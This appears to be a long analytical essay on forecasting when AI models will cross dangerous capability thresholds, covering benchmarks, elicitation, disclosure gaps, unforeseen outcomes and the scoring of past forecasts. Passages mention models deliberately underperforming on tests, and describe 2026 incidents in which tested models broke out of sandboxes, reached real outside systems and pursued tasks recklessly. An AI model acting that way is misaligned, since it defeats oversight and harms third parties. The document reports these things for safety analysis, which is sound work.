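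Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that on every measure of AI ability, a higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another but doesn't show how much better. This matters a great deal for predicting when a model will cross a threshold, because the forecaster has to estimate how far away the threshold is. It matters less for deciding whether a model has already crossed, which only requires knowing which side of the threshold it is on.

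Ho and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by combining many benchmarks. They fitted their formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used the models with scores on several benchmarks to place all the benchmarks on one scale. The combined measure explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks that had enough data. The research group Epoch AI now uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

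The index assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164. Astra and Sol are four points apart overall, yet Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in every completed run and Sol never did. A combined index is useful for tracking the general pace of progress, but it can hide a large difference in the skill that a threshold concerns.

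Combining tests also doesn't help if most of the evidence comes from one source. Of the 71 main quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. These measurements are useful, but they share tasks and methods, so any flaw in the programme could affect them all in the same way. Costa calculates that the results are as concentrated as if they came from fewer than two equally large sources.

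### Why weak elicitation makes models look less able

Before a full test, METR elicits a model's abilities by trying it on a small set of practice tasks, choosing tools that suit it and fixing failures unrelated to its ability. If testers do this elicitation badly, the model will fail at tasks it could have done. The opposite error can't happen, because no prompt or tool can bring out an ability that the model and its tools combined don't have.

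Poor elicitation only lowers a score, so averaging over more tests with the same set-up won't cancel out the error. Scores can still be too high for other reasons, such as a model memorising the answers or finding a way to cheat, which is why METR's staff check suspicious runs by hand.

The size of the error depends on what the testers leave out, such as extra attempts. In the software-repair experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, a tester who allowed one attempt would have missed about a third of the tasks that one model could solve in five attempts. This difference matters when an attacker can keep trying and can easily tell when an attack has worked. Better tools, better prompts or further training might add to it.

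Costa also cites research showing that a fixed limit on computing power during a test can make models look weaker than they are and change their ranking. A forecaster might then see no progress between two models only because the limit was too low for the newer one to reach its full performance.

Poor elicitation makes a failed test much less informative than a successful one. In the earlier example, a model is equally likely to be strong (a 90% chance of crossing a threshold) or weak (10%), and each kind passes a direct test at those same rates. Now suppose there is a 30% risk that the testers' set-up is so poor that a strong model does no better than a weak one.

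| Test results | Chance the model is strong, with good elicitation | Chance it is strong, with a 30% risk of poor elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 90% | 87% |
| One failure | 10% | 27% |
| Five failures | Less than 0.01% | 23% |

Failures are now less convincing than before, though a pass is almost as convincing. After five failures, there is still a 23% chance that the model is strong and a 28% chance that it will cross the threshold. More failures with the same set-up would hardly change either figure, because they would be just as likely whether the model was weak or the set-up was poor. To learn more, the developer would have to check the set-up, for instance by asking a second team to test the model with different tools.

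A safety report that a model did not reach a threshold is therefore weaker evidence than a report that it did. A negative result is also weaker evidence if the model recognises the test and deliberately does badly, and better prompts may not help in that case.

Elicitation also affects trends. If testers underrate every model by the same proportion, the estimated growth rate will be right, but the predicted crossing date will be too late by a fixed amount. If their elicitation improves over time, that improvement will account for some of the models' apparent progress.

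### What developers keep to themselves

Outsiders who want to forecast the next model need to know what goes into it. Costa looked for estimates of the most basic input, the computing power used in training, and found them for 43 of the 62 systems. These were all 35 open-weight systems and only 8 of the 27 closed ones. None of the closed systems released in 2026 had an estimate.

METR time horizons were available for 26 of the systems, all of them closed. Only seven of these also had an estimate of computing power, and studying how one depends on the other requires both.

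Part of this shortage may come from how Costa built the sample, which contains no time horizons for open-weight systems. METR has measured several, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, according to its log of updates. Adding those would give a forecaster more than seven cases, but it wouldn't supply the missing figures for the newest closed models, which are usually the first to approach a threshold.

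Those figures are missing because companies chose not to publish them. A forecaster who uses only the available data is therefore extrapolating from older and open models to others that may differ. Even a smooth line through the seven points may not show whether the improvement came from computing power, better data or better training methods.

If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, knowing the size of the next run only to within a factor of ten leaves an uncertainty equal to about 1.7 years of growth. Even the exact figure would not account for changes in training methods, such as the additional reinforcement learning that made OpenAI's o1 much more capable than GPT-4o.

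A developer already has this information about its own models. Costa notes that the audit covers only public evidence, so it doesn't limit what developers can infer.

Outsiders can sometimes get partial access. In October 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A speedup could matter a great deal for forecasts, because it would bring the next threshold closer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the published study as heavily redacted and reports its estimate that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at the company. Other forecasters can use that estimate, but they can't fully check how METR reached it.

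### From a test score to a real ability

A forecaster could predict a test score perfectly and still be wrong about what the model can do outside the test. METR's time-horizon tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a computer can check. METR warns that most jobs are messier, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day of a professional's work. The people it times are also new to each task, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project.

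A time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds about 50% of the time, and it doesn't show which tasks the model can do. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If an attack depends on a step the model always fails, the 50% average overstates the model's chance of completing the attack.

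Several studies have found that models do worse when people judge their work. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would reject many of the code changes that pass a popular automated test. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives the rejected share as half and the reasons as poor code quality or broken conventions. In METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

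Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates a much larger gap by comparing benchmark time horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google published about real work inside their companies. The benchmark horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If horizons double every four months, a gap of that size represents about 20 months of progress.

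These ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from Epoch's index instead of measuring them, and because the companies' tasks differ from METR's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. If that finding holds up, it is more important than the ratios, because a widening gap would mean that the benchmark trend also gives the wrong pace, while a constant gap would only delay a crossing by a fixed time.

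Applying the same discount to every threshold would be a mistake. Cotra points out that AI agents have completed some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months, far longer than the agents' measured time horizons at the time. Breaking into a network may be more like writing a compiler than like office work, because an attacker can usually tell whether each step has worked. But a real network may have staff who notice the intrusion, and AISI's Zero Energy had none. Nobody can tell from the test score alone which of these differences matters more.

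### What more testing can and cannot fix

More testing can close much of the gap in knowledge about existing models, but only if it is the right kind of testing. Repeating the same tasks reduces the effect of chance on a score, but it doesn't help when a model is too capable for the test. Measuring such a model requires longer tasks, and people willing to spend days on them to establish how hard they are. To link an old test to its replacement, someone has to run both on the same models, including old ones that no longer attract much interest.

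Testing existing models cannot reveal how much computing power a company plans to use for its next one. Outsiders have to estimate it from indirect evidence unless the company discloses it. Figures published with a finished model help forecasters understand the past but come too late for forecasting that model. In the terms used earlier, disclosures and test scores belong to different acquisition classes.

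Some thresholds, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, also require data about people. A model may answer every exam question correctly and still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask or can't carry out the instructions. Testers would need to randomly assign novices to do a safe but similar laboratory task with or without the model, then compare the results. METR has used human participants to study a less dangerous question, how AI affects the productivity of experienced open-source programmers.

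Trials that compare novices working with and without a model need many participants. If 10% of novices succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it, a standard trial needs about 62 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model raises the success rate only to 20%, the trial needs about 200 in each group. A small trial that finds no significant effect is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

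Trials also take time, and developers may release a stronger model before the results are ready. Testers could run a quick automated test on each model that goes through a trial. If its scores predict how much the models help novices, testers could use it to judge later models sooner. This would require trials of several models, because a single trial can't show how the benefit to novices changes as the test score rises.

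## What happens when nobody asked the question?

Longer tasks, better elicitation and trials with novices help answer questions that someone has asked. But a forecaster can also fail to list a possible outcome. Because a forecast divides 100% of the probability among the outcomes it lists, an unlisted outcome gets none, however likely it is.

A forecaster who can't be sure of an answer because of chance, irreducible computation or missing measurements can still assign a probability, such as 50%, and plan for both results. When nobody has asked the question, there is no forecast to plan around, and nothing prompts anyone to look for evidence.

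The entropy calculation leaves out any question that nobody asked. For the model whose chance of crossing a network intrusion threshold is either 10% or 90%, the uncertainty would still split into 0.469 aleatoric bits and 0.531 epistemic bits if the model also had a second dangerous ability that nobody had considered. Five good intrusion tests would cut the epistemic part to about 0.018 bits, and the forecaster would seem to have almost nothing left to learn about the model. Scoring the forecasts afterwards doesn't reveal the gap either, because a Brier score covers only the questions that forecasters answered.

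### Why the standard theory has no place for unlisted outcomes

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. An insurer can work out the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, but someone launching an unfamiliar product has no such records.

Knight seems to have assumed that people know the possible outcomes and lack only the probabilities, although writers often use "Knightian uncertainty" to describe unforeseen events. A standard example of known outcomes with unknown probabilities, due to Daniel Ellsberg, is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Nobody can measure the chance of drawing a black ball, but it must lie between zero and two thirds, and everyone knows that the ball will be red, black or yellow. When nobody has asked the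 question, the outcome may be one that nobody had listed as a possibility.

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the standard theory of rational choice its modern form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, a person lists every possible state of the world, gives each one a probability, and chooses the action with the best expected result. Savage knew that nobody could do this for everything, and he thought it absurd even for planning a picnic. He proposed applying the theory to "small worlds", simplified descriptions that ignore most distinctions. A forecast about a capability threshold is a very small world, with one state in which the model crosses the threshold and one in which it doesn't. Savage admitted that he had no rule for choosing a small world and thought the choice might always depend on judgement and experience, so his theory helps a forecaster only after they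 have decided what to include.

Evidence can't fix a bad choice either. Under Bayes's rule, the usual method for revising probabilities, evidence rules out some states and their probability is divided among the states that remain. A state that starts with zero probability stays at zero, and the rule can't add a state that was missing from the list.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly been in this position. They chose the best theory they could think of, and later scientists accepted a very different one that nobody had conceived of at the time. One of his main cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, which held that a parent's organs gave off particles that passed to the offspring. Darwin seems never to have considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. Stanford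 concluded that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too. Critics reply that far more people now search for alternatives than in Darwin's time.

Karl Popper argued more generally that nobody can scientifically predict how knowledge will grow, because anyone who could predict a future discovery in detail would already have made it.

Neither argument shows how often AI forecasters miss something important. Popper's applies to the content of a discovery, but a forecaster who can't predict how a model will break into a network can still expect it to do so. Stanford's relies on a long historical record, and AI forecasting has only a short one.

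### How to revise beliefs after a discovery

Once someone does discover a new possibility, they have to fit it into their existing beliefs. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derived a rule for doing this from assumptions about rational choice. The new possibility takes its probability from all the old ones in proportion, so the old ones keep the same odds relative to each other. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives the rule as

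new P(E) / new P(F) = old P(E) / old P(F),

for any two events E and F that the person already had in mind.

Columbus is one of Karni and Vierø's examples. He could plan for reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not for finding a continent he had never conceived of. Suppose he had put the first three outcomes at 40%, 40% and 20%. If he then learned that an unknown continent might be in the way and gave that a 25% chance, their rule would lower the others to 30%, 30% and 15%, leaving India as likely as turning back. The rule doesn't explain where the 25% comes from, and it doesn't help anyone who hasn't yet learned of the new possibility.

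It is also not obvious that the old odds should stay the same. In the example, an unknown continent would suggest that Columbus had misjudged the size of the ocean, which should make reaching India less likely relative to turning back. In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2020) propose a different model, in which people also learn from a discovery how much they had been unaware of, so their uncertainty about other matters can rise or fall. *Unforeseen Evidence* generalises the original rule by combining the discovery with an ordinary update on evidence. The old odds then stay fixed only if the discovery rules nothing out.

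Karni and Vierø also describe surprises that involve only familiar things. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but believed that one could not lead to the other. In Karni and Vierø's terms, the outcome was conceivable, but the doctors gave it a probability of zero. This kind of surprise is easier to prevent than Columbus's, because someone can go through pairs of familiar things and ask whether one could cause the other.

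### Estimating the chance of something new

A forecaster can't give a probability to a particular event they have never thought of, but they can give one to the event that *something* new will happen. Schipper (2024) makes this distinction in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* and describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. A forecaster who is unaware in this sense can still know that they probably are.

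The best-known estimate of the chance of something new comes from codebreaking. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while working on the German navy's Enigma machine, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, published it as a method for naturalists and credited Turing with the main formula. If a naturalist has caught N animals, and n₁ species appear exactly once among them, then

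chance that the next animal belongs to a new species ≈ n₁ / N.

Suppose a safety team has sorted 200 reports of AI incidents into kinds, and 12 of the kinds appear only once. The estimated chance that the next report will be of a new kind is 12 / 200, or 6%. This works because, if the team set aside one of the 200 reports at random, there would be a 6% chance that the other 199 included none of its kind. The next report should have nearly the same chance of being new, provided it comes from the same source.

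The estimate needs no theory of what the unseen kinds are or how many exist, but it can be imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any mixture of kinds, due to McAllester and Ortiz. With 95% confidence, the error is at most

1/N + 2.42 √(ln 80 / N).

For 200 reports this is 36 percentage points, so the guarantee allows a true chance as high as 42%. With 20,000 reports it falls to 3.6 points. The typical error is much smaller, because the guarantee has to cover the worst case.

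The estimate also depends on how the team sorts the reports. If it used broader categories and only three kinds appeared once, the estimate would be 1.5%. If it used finer categories and 30 kinds appeared once, the estimate would be 15%. All three figures can be correct, because each is based on a different definition of what counts as new.

Schipper studies a more general formula that treats the chance of novelty as a personal belief. After T observations that include K different kinds,

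chance of something new = (αK + θ) / (T + θ).

θ reflects how strongly the person expected novelty at the start, and α reflects how much each new kind leads them to expect more. Suppose the 200 reports contain 40 kinds. With α = 0.3 and θ = 0, the chance of a new kind is again 6%. With α = 0 and θ = 1, a rule that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838, the chance is 1 in 201, or 0.5%. Schipper shows how to work out someone's α and θ from the bets they would accept, but this reveals only what they believe, so a forecaster still needs data on AI incidents to learn which values suit them.

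### When the source of the incidents changes

Good's method assumes a random sample from a single population. AI incidents don't fit that description well, because new models arrive every few months and people keep finding new uses for them.

Software testers face a similar problem in fuzzing, where they feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Simple fuzzers choose each input without regard to earlier results, so the Good–Turing estimate suits them. Greybox fuzzers learn from earlier inputs, so they become more likely to find a given flaw as testing goes on. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for simple fuzzers substantially underestimate the risk that remains in greybox fuzzing. An engineer who relied on them might stop testing orders of magnitude too early to reach the intended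 level of safety. Incident estimates for AI misuse could be too low for the same reason if attackers learn from each other's attempts.

A change in the mixture of models has a similar effect. Suppose 180 of the 200 reports concern chatbots and 20 concern agents that act on their own, and that 9 of the 12 kinds seen once came from the agents. The estimated chance that the next report is new is then

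- 3 / 180, or about 2%, if it concerns a chatbot
- 9 / 20, or 45%, if it concerns an agent.

If half of next year's reports concern agents, the overall chance is about 23%, almost four times the original estimate. The team can make this correction because its records already include some agents. It could not do the same for a type of system that did not exist when it collected the reports.

Even a good estimate gives only the total probability of unseen kinds. The team could assign 6% to "something not on this list" in its forecast, which would add 0.33 bits of uncertainty about whether the next report will be new. If it knew that the 6% was spread evenly over 100 unseen kinds, there would be another 0.40 bits of uncertainty about which one, but nobody can count kinds that they haven't conceived of.

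The total doesn't show how much harm to expect either, since a harmless oddity and a disaster each count as one report. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover unknown consequences and put a value on them before they can describe them. A safety team has to make the same kind of guess when it decides how much money to keep in reserve.

### The persuasion threshold that OpenAI removed

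A forecaster can pose a question well and still leave out the outcome that happens. OpenAI (2023) listed persuasion as one of four risk categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. A model would be rated High if its content was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, the median respondent gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its persuasion rating from Medium to High.

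OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Epoch AI reports that the organisers could no longer settle the question and recorded its result as not applicable.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now sets thresholds only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI moved some other risks, such as nuclear risks, to a list of research topics. It said that the risks from persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm, and argued that many of them needed solutions at the level of society. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

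In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even put persuasion on the research list. He also thought that defending only against dangers someone can describe in detail was a losing strategy. His objection applies to the requirement that a risk be measurable, which makes forecasts easier to score but tends to exclude the dangers that people understand least.

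The survey's respondents had considered persuasive AI and made a forecast about it. The problem was that they could only answer "yes" or "no", with no option for the category being removed. A respondent might have thought that removal had a 10% chance, and that "yes" had a 40% chance if the category survived. With a third option, they could have forecast 36% for "yes", 54% for "no" and 10% for removal, and the organisers could have scored that forecast. OpenAI had called its framework a living document and its risk levels speculative, so forecasters had some reason to consider changes to the framework.

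The removal also left open whether AI had become more persuasive. Without the developer's official answer, anyone who still wanted to know had to find another measure. OpenAI later returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework defines levels for cyberattacks but none for "harmful manipulation". OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A forecaster who wanted to repeat the 2025 question would have to decide what counts as passing the threshold.

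### The test incidents of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Anthropic's models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic later found a fourth case.

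Forecasters had long asked when models would be able to break into real systems. The question here was whether a test of that ability could itself cause a break-in. A forecaster could get the first question exactly right without ever thinking of the second. Anthropic observed that a test containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". As with the bowls of water in Panama, testers knew about the tests and break-ins but had not connected the two well enough to check.

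After OpenAI's disclosure raised the question, Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23 and had found the first three cases by the next day. The earliest of these dated from April. Anthropic found the fourth, from January, only in August because its first search had missed the relevant records. The evidence had been in the company's files for months, but it had no reason to look until the disclosure.

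Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the company's testing before release "did not anticipate" the incidents. The company had never run an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. It has since added such tests but thinks other gaps probably remain.

But people had warned of something similar in writing. Fifteen months before it disclosed such an escape, OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that models able to act on their own for long periods might get past technical safeguards such as sandboxing, which means running software in a sealed environment. In the incidents involving its own models, Anthropic found that the models explained away evidence that their targets were real and pursued their task recklessly. It had described milder forms of both faults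 in reports published with earlier models, so Anthropic does not consider the incidents a new kind of misalignment.

The warnings were less specific than they look in hindsight. OpenAI was worried that an escape would undermine its ability to monitor other risks, and it gave no probability or date. Its warning fits its own incident better than it fits Anthropic's, in which the models used a connection that someone had left open. It's also easy to find a matching warning after the event, because safety documents describe many dangers, most of which have not happened. A fair test would also count the warnings about those dangers.

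Whether the incidents were new also depends on the classification. Anthropic had already seen the kinds of model faults involved, so a Good–Turing estimate based on those kinds would not have counted the incidents as novel. If incidents are instead classified by how the harm came about, "a safety test damages an outsider" may well have been a new category for many people.

### Is an unposed question epistemic?

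By the usual definition, this uncertainty is epistemic, because whether Anthropic's test machines were connected to the internet was already settled and a check would have revealed it. The surprise also depended partly on who was forecasting. Escape from a test environment was on OpenAI's list in 2025, and a forecaster who had read that list could have given that event a probability.

Calling an error epistemic suggests that more data would reduce it, but the standard way to choose data is to estimate how much each possible measurement would reduce uncertainty about the listed outcomes. The estimated benefit is therefore always zero for an outcome that isn't on the list. A team that spent its whole budget this way would become more certain about the questions it already had, but would never pay for a measurement that was useful only for a question it hadn't thought of.

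The idea of an acquisition class, the kinds of new data that a forecaster can collect, doesn't solve this problem. Anthropic already had the data for the first three cases in its records of 141,006 relevant test runs. It could in principle have reduced the error without collecting anything new, but the error remained until someone else's disclosure prompted a search. Young's distinction between more data of the same sort and data from a different source doesn't cover this, because it applies only when the forecaster knows what they are trying to find out.

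Measured epistemic uncertainty is also misleading if readers take it as the total. A forecaster who reports 0.018 bits after five intrusion tests has learned a great deal about intrusion, but a reader might conclude that the model holds few surprises of any kind. Forecasts would be clearer if they reported both the remaining uncertainty about the listed threshold and the chance that the next serious incident will be of a kind not on the list. The second figure will usually be rough, and the forecaster should state how they sorted past incidents and which systems those incidents came from. Tests can reduce the first figure, but addressing the second requires open-ended testing, people with different experience to add to the list, and developers who publish their accidents promptly. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, led Anthropic to search its own records within two days.

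## Which errors in past forecasts belong to which kind?

Since late 2024, hundreds of people have made forecasts about AI that are precise enough to score, and many of the results are now known. Most of these forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. It is harder to say why they were wrong, because a single miss rarely shows whether a forecaster was unlucky or ignorant. Better evidence comes from patterns across many questions and from the reasons forecasters gave at the time.

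### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, invited the public to forecast how AI would do in 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Epoch AI reports that half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were probably more bullish than almost any other group.

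Five of the questions asked for the best score on a benchmark by the end of the year:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score shown to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
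| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

(On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a strong expert solution, so a model can score higher than 1.)

The median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was almost exactly right, partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 24%, up from the previous best of 2%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10 points too high, so the errors largely offset each other in the overall median.

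Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 ranges contained it, which suggests excellent calibration, though the ranges were tested against only five results. On Cybench, only 70% of the ranges contained the result, and one more surprise of that size would have made the whole group look overconfident.

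### What three risk ratings can show

The survey also covered capability thresholds directly. Respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would raise its rating in each of the four risk categories of its 2023 framework by the end of 2025. Without persuasion, which OpenAI later dropped, three questions had an answer:

| Category | Rise in question | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
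| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to High | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes |

The Brier score of these medians is

(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3 = 0.26,

slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by answering 50% every time. That sounds damning. But suppose the three probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent. All three would still happen 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.65 = 12% of the time, and the expected Brier score would be 0.23, not much better than the actual one. The events probably weren't independent either, since one strong model can raise several ratings. If they were as closely linked as those probabilities allow, all three would happen 30% of the time.

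A rival forecaster who had given each event an 80% chance would have put the chance of all three at 51%. That is a little more than four times the chance implied by the survey's median, so the results are weak evidence that the median was too low. Three outcomes are too few to tell whether the error came from bad luck or poor knowledge.

The score also depends on how the organisers resolved one question. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question on chemical and biological risks unresolved, because OpenAI had changed how it tracked them. The organisers later counted it as a yes. Without that question, the forecasters' Brier score would be 0.14, which would look fairly good.

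Respondents' written reasons are more informative. Many argued that models would struggle to help experts invent a new kind of biological threat, and Epoch thinks they were right. But a model could also reach High by giving real help to someone with only basic training, which respondents didn't expect. By May 2025, OpenAI had reported that its own biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of helping novices in this way. Anyone who saw that report could have raised their forecast well above 30%, so at least part of the error was epistemic. That part was also mechanism-reducible, because the useful evidence came from OpenAI's own tests rather than public benchmark scores.

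### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts by different groups, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

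In August 2025, Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of 339 experts who answer precise questions about AI every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). As a member, he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% a year before that. He was more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks.

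Some researchers' forecasts were wrong by decades. More than 1,000 published AI researchers took part in a December 2024 survey that asked when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one such problem that its AI agents had found, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

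*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, is the best-known forecast that erred in the other direction. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). At that rate, 12 months of predicted progress would take about 18 months. They raised the figure to about 75% as more data came in, and in August 2026, with Halstead, they put it at 70% to 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

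These grades depend on how the predictions are averaged. The 65% averages over categories of prediction, such as revenue and computing power. In the same February data, the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A grade below 100% also doesn't prove that the forecast was bad. The scenario followed the year its writers thought most likely, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they thought progress would probably be slower than in the scenario.

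One part of the comparison then reversed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's study of Anthropic to calculate that, in November, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of AI 2027. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by then.

Taken together, these records count against the idea that nobody could have expected the progress of 2025 and 2026. On most measures, events fell between the forecasts of superforecasters and those of the AI 2027 group, and both groups worked largely from public evidence. (The AI 2027 group also drew on experience inside OpenAI.)

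### What misses in the same direction show

If a forecaster's errors came only from independent bad luck, some forecasts would be too high and others too low, and ten forecasts in a row that were too low would be unlikely. So when most forecasters are too low on most questions, it is natural to conclude that they all lacked some important knowledge.

Forecasters can be too low on every question without having been careless. Suppose five thresholds share the same unknown chance of being crossed by some model this year, and that chance is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The sensible forecast for each is 50%. If the five events were independent with a true chance of 50%, all five would happen only 3% of the time. With the shared chance, all five happen about 30% of the time, and a forecaster who did everything right would then be too low on every question.

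A standard formula shows how little such a record contains. If n outcomes have a correlation of r with each other, they reveal as much about a forecaster's average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent outcomes. In the example r is 0.64, so five outcomes are worth about 1.4. A hundred would be worth less than 1.6. Todd's list of misses is impressive, but many of them may be the same miss counted several times.

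A new training method may well be the shared cause. Around the end of 2024, developers learned to train models to reason at length before answering, and scores on mathematics, programming and cybersecurity all rose faster afterwards. Someone who forecast all three in early 2024 could have guessed too low each time because they didn't anticipate this one development.

One way to tell shared bad luck from a persistent mistake is to check whether forecasters updated after each result. In the example, after one model crosses one threshold, the forecast for the next should rise from 50% to 82%, and after a second crossing it should rise to 89%. A forecaster who still says 50% at that point is ignoring evidence. This test works only if results arrive one at a time, because forecasters can't update on results they haven't seen.

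The FrontierMath forecasts come close to such a test. Before o3, a forecast that was 30 points too low may have been a sensible response to the evidence, because models were scoring 2%. After o3, the survey's respondents adjusted, if anything too far. Yet Todd's forecast for the end of 2026, made at least seven months later, was 32%, below the 40% that the survey's median respondent had expected for the end of 2025. AI Digest had already published that figure. The surprise of o3 can't excuse this error, because Todd made the forecast after o3's result was known.

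Todd gives two reasons why he predicted slower progress than occurred. First, AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he wasn't sure whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts were often about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He lacked knowledge that mostly only time could provide. Second, he misread growth curves. When a score grows by a constant multiple, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had been treating it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. He says he had corrected both problems by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were better after that.

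Repeated revisions in the same direction can also suggest that a forecaster is reacting too slowly. A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next month should raise it now, so sensible revisions should be about equally likely to go either way. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August, and much earlier in November. Three revisions in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in four, so they are only weak evidence that the group was reacting too slowly.

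Part of the April revision may not have reflected progress. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists among its reasons that METR's revised test showed a faster trend than the old version. Costa's comparison of the two versions suggests that some of that difference may come from changes to the test.

### Bias, information and noise

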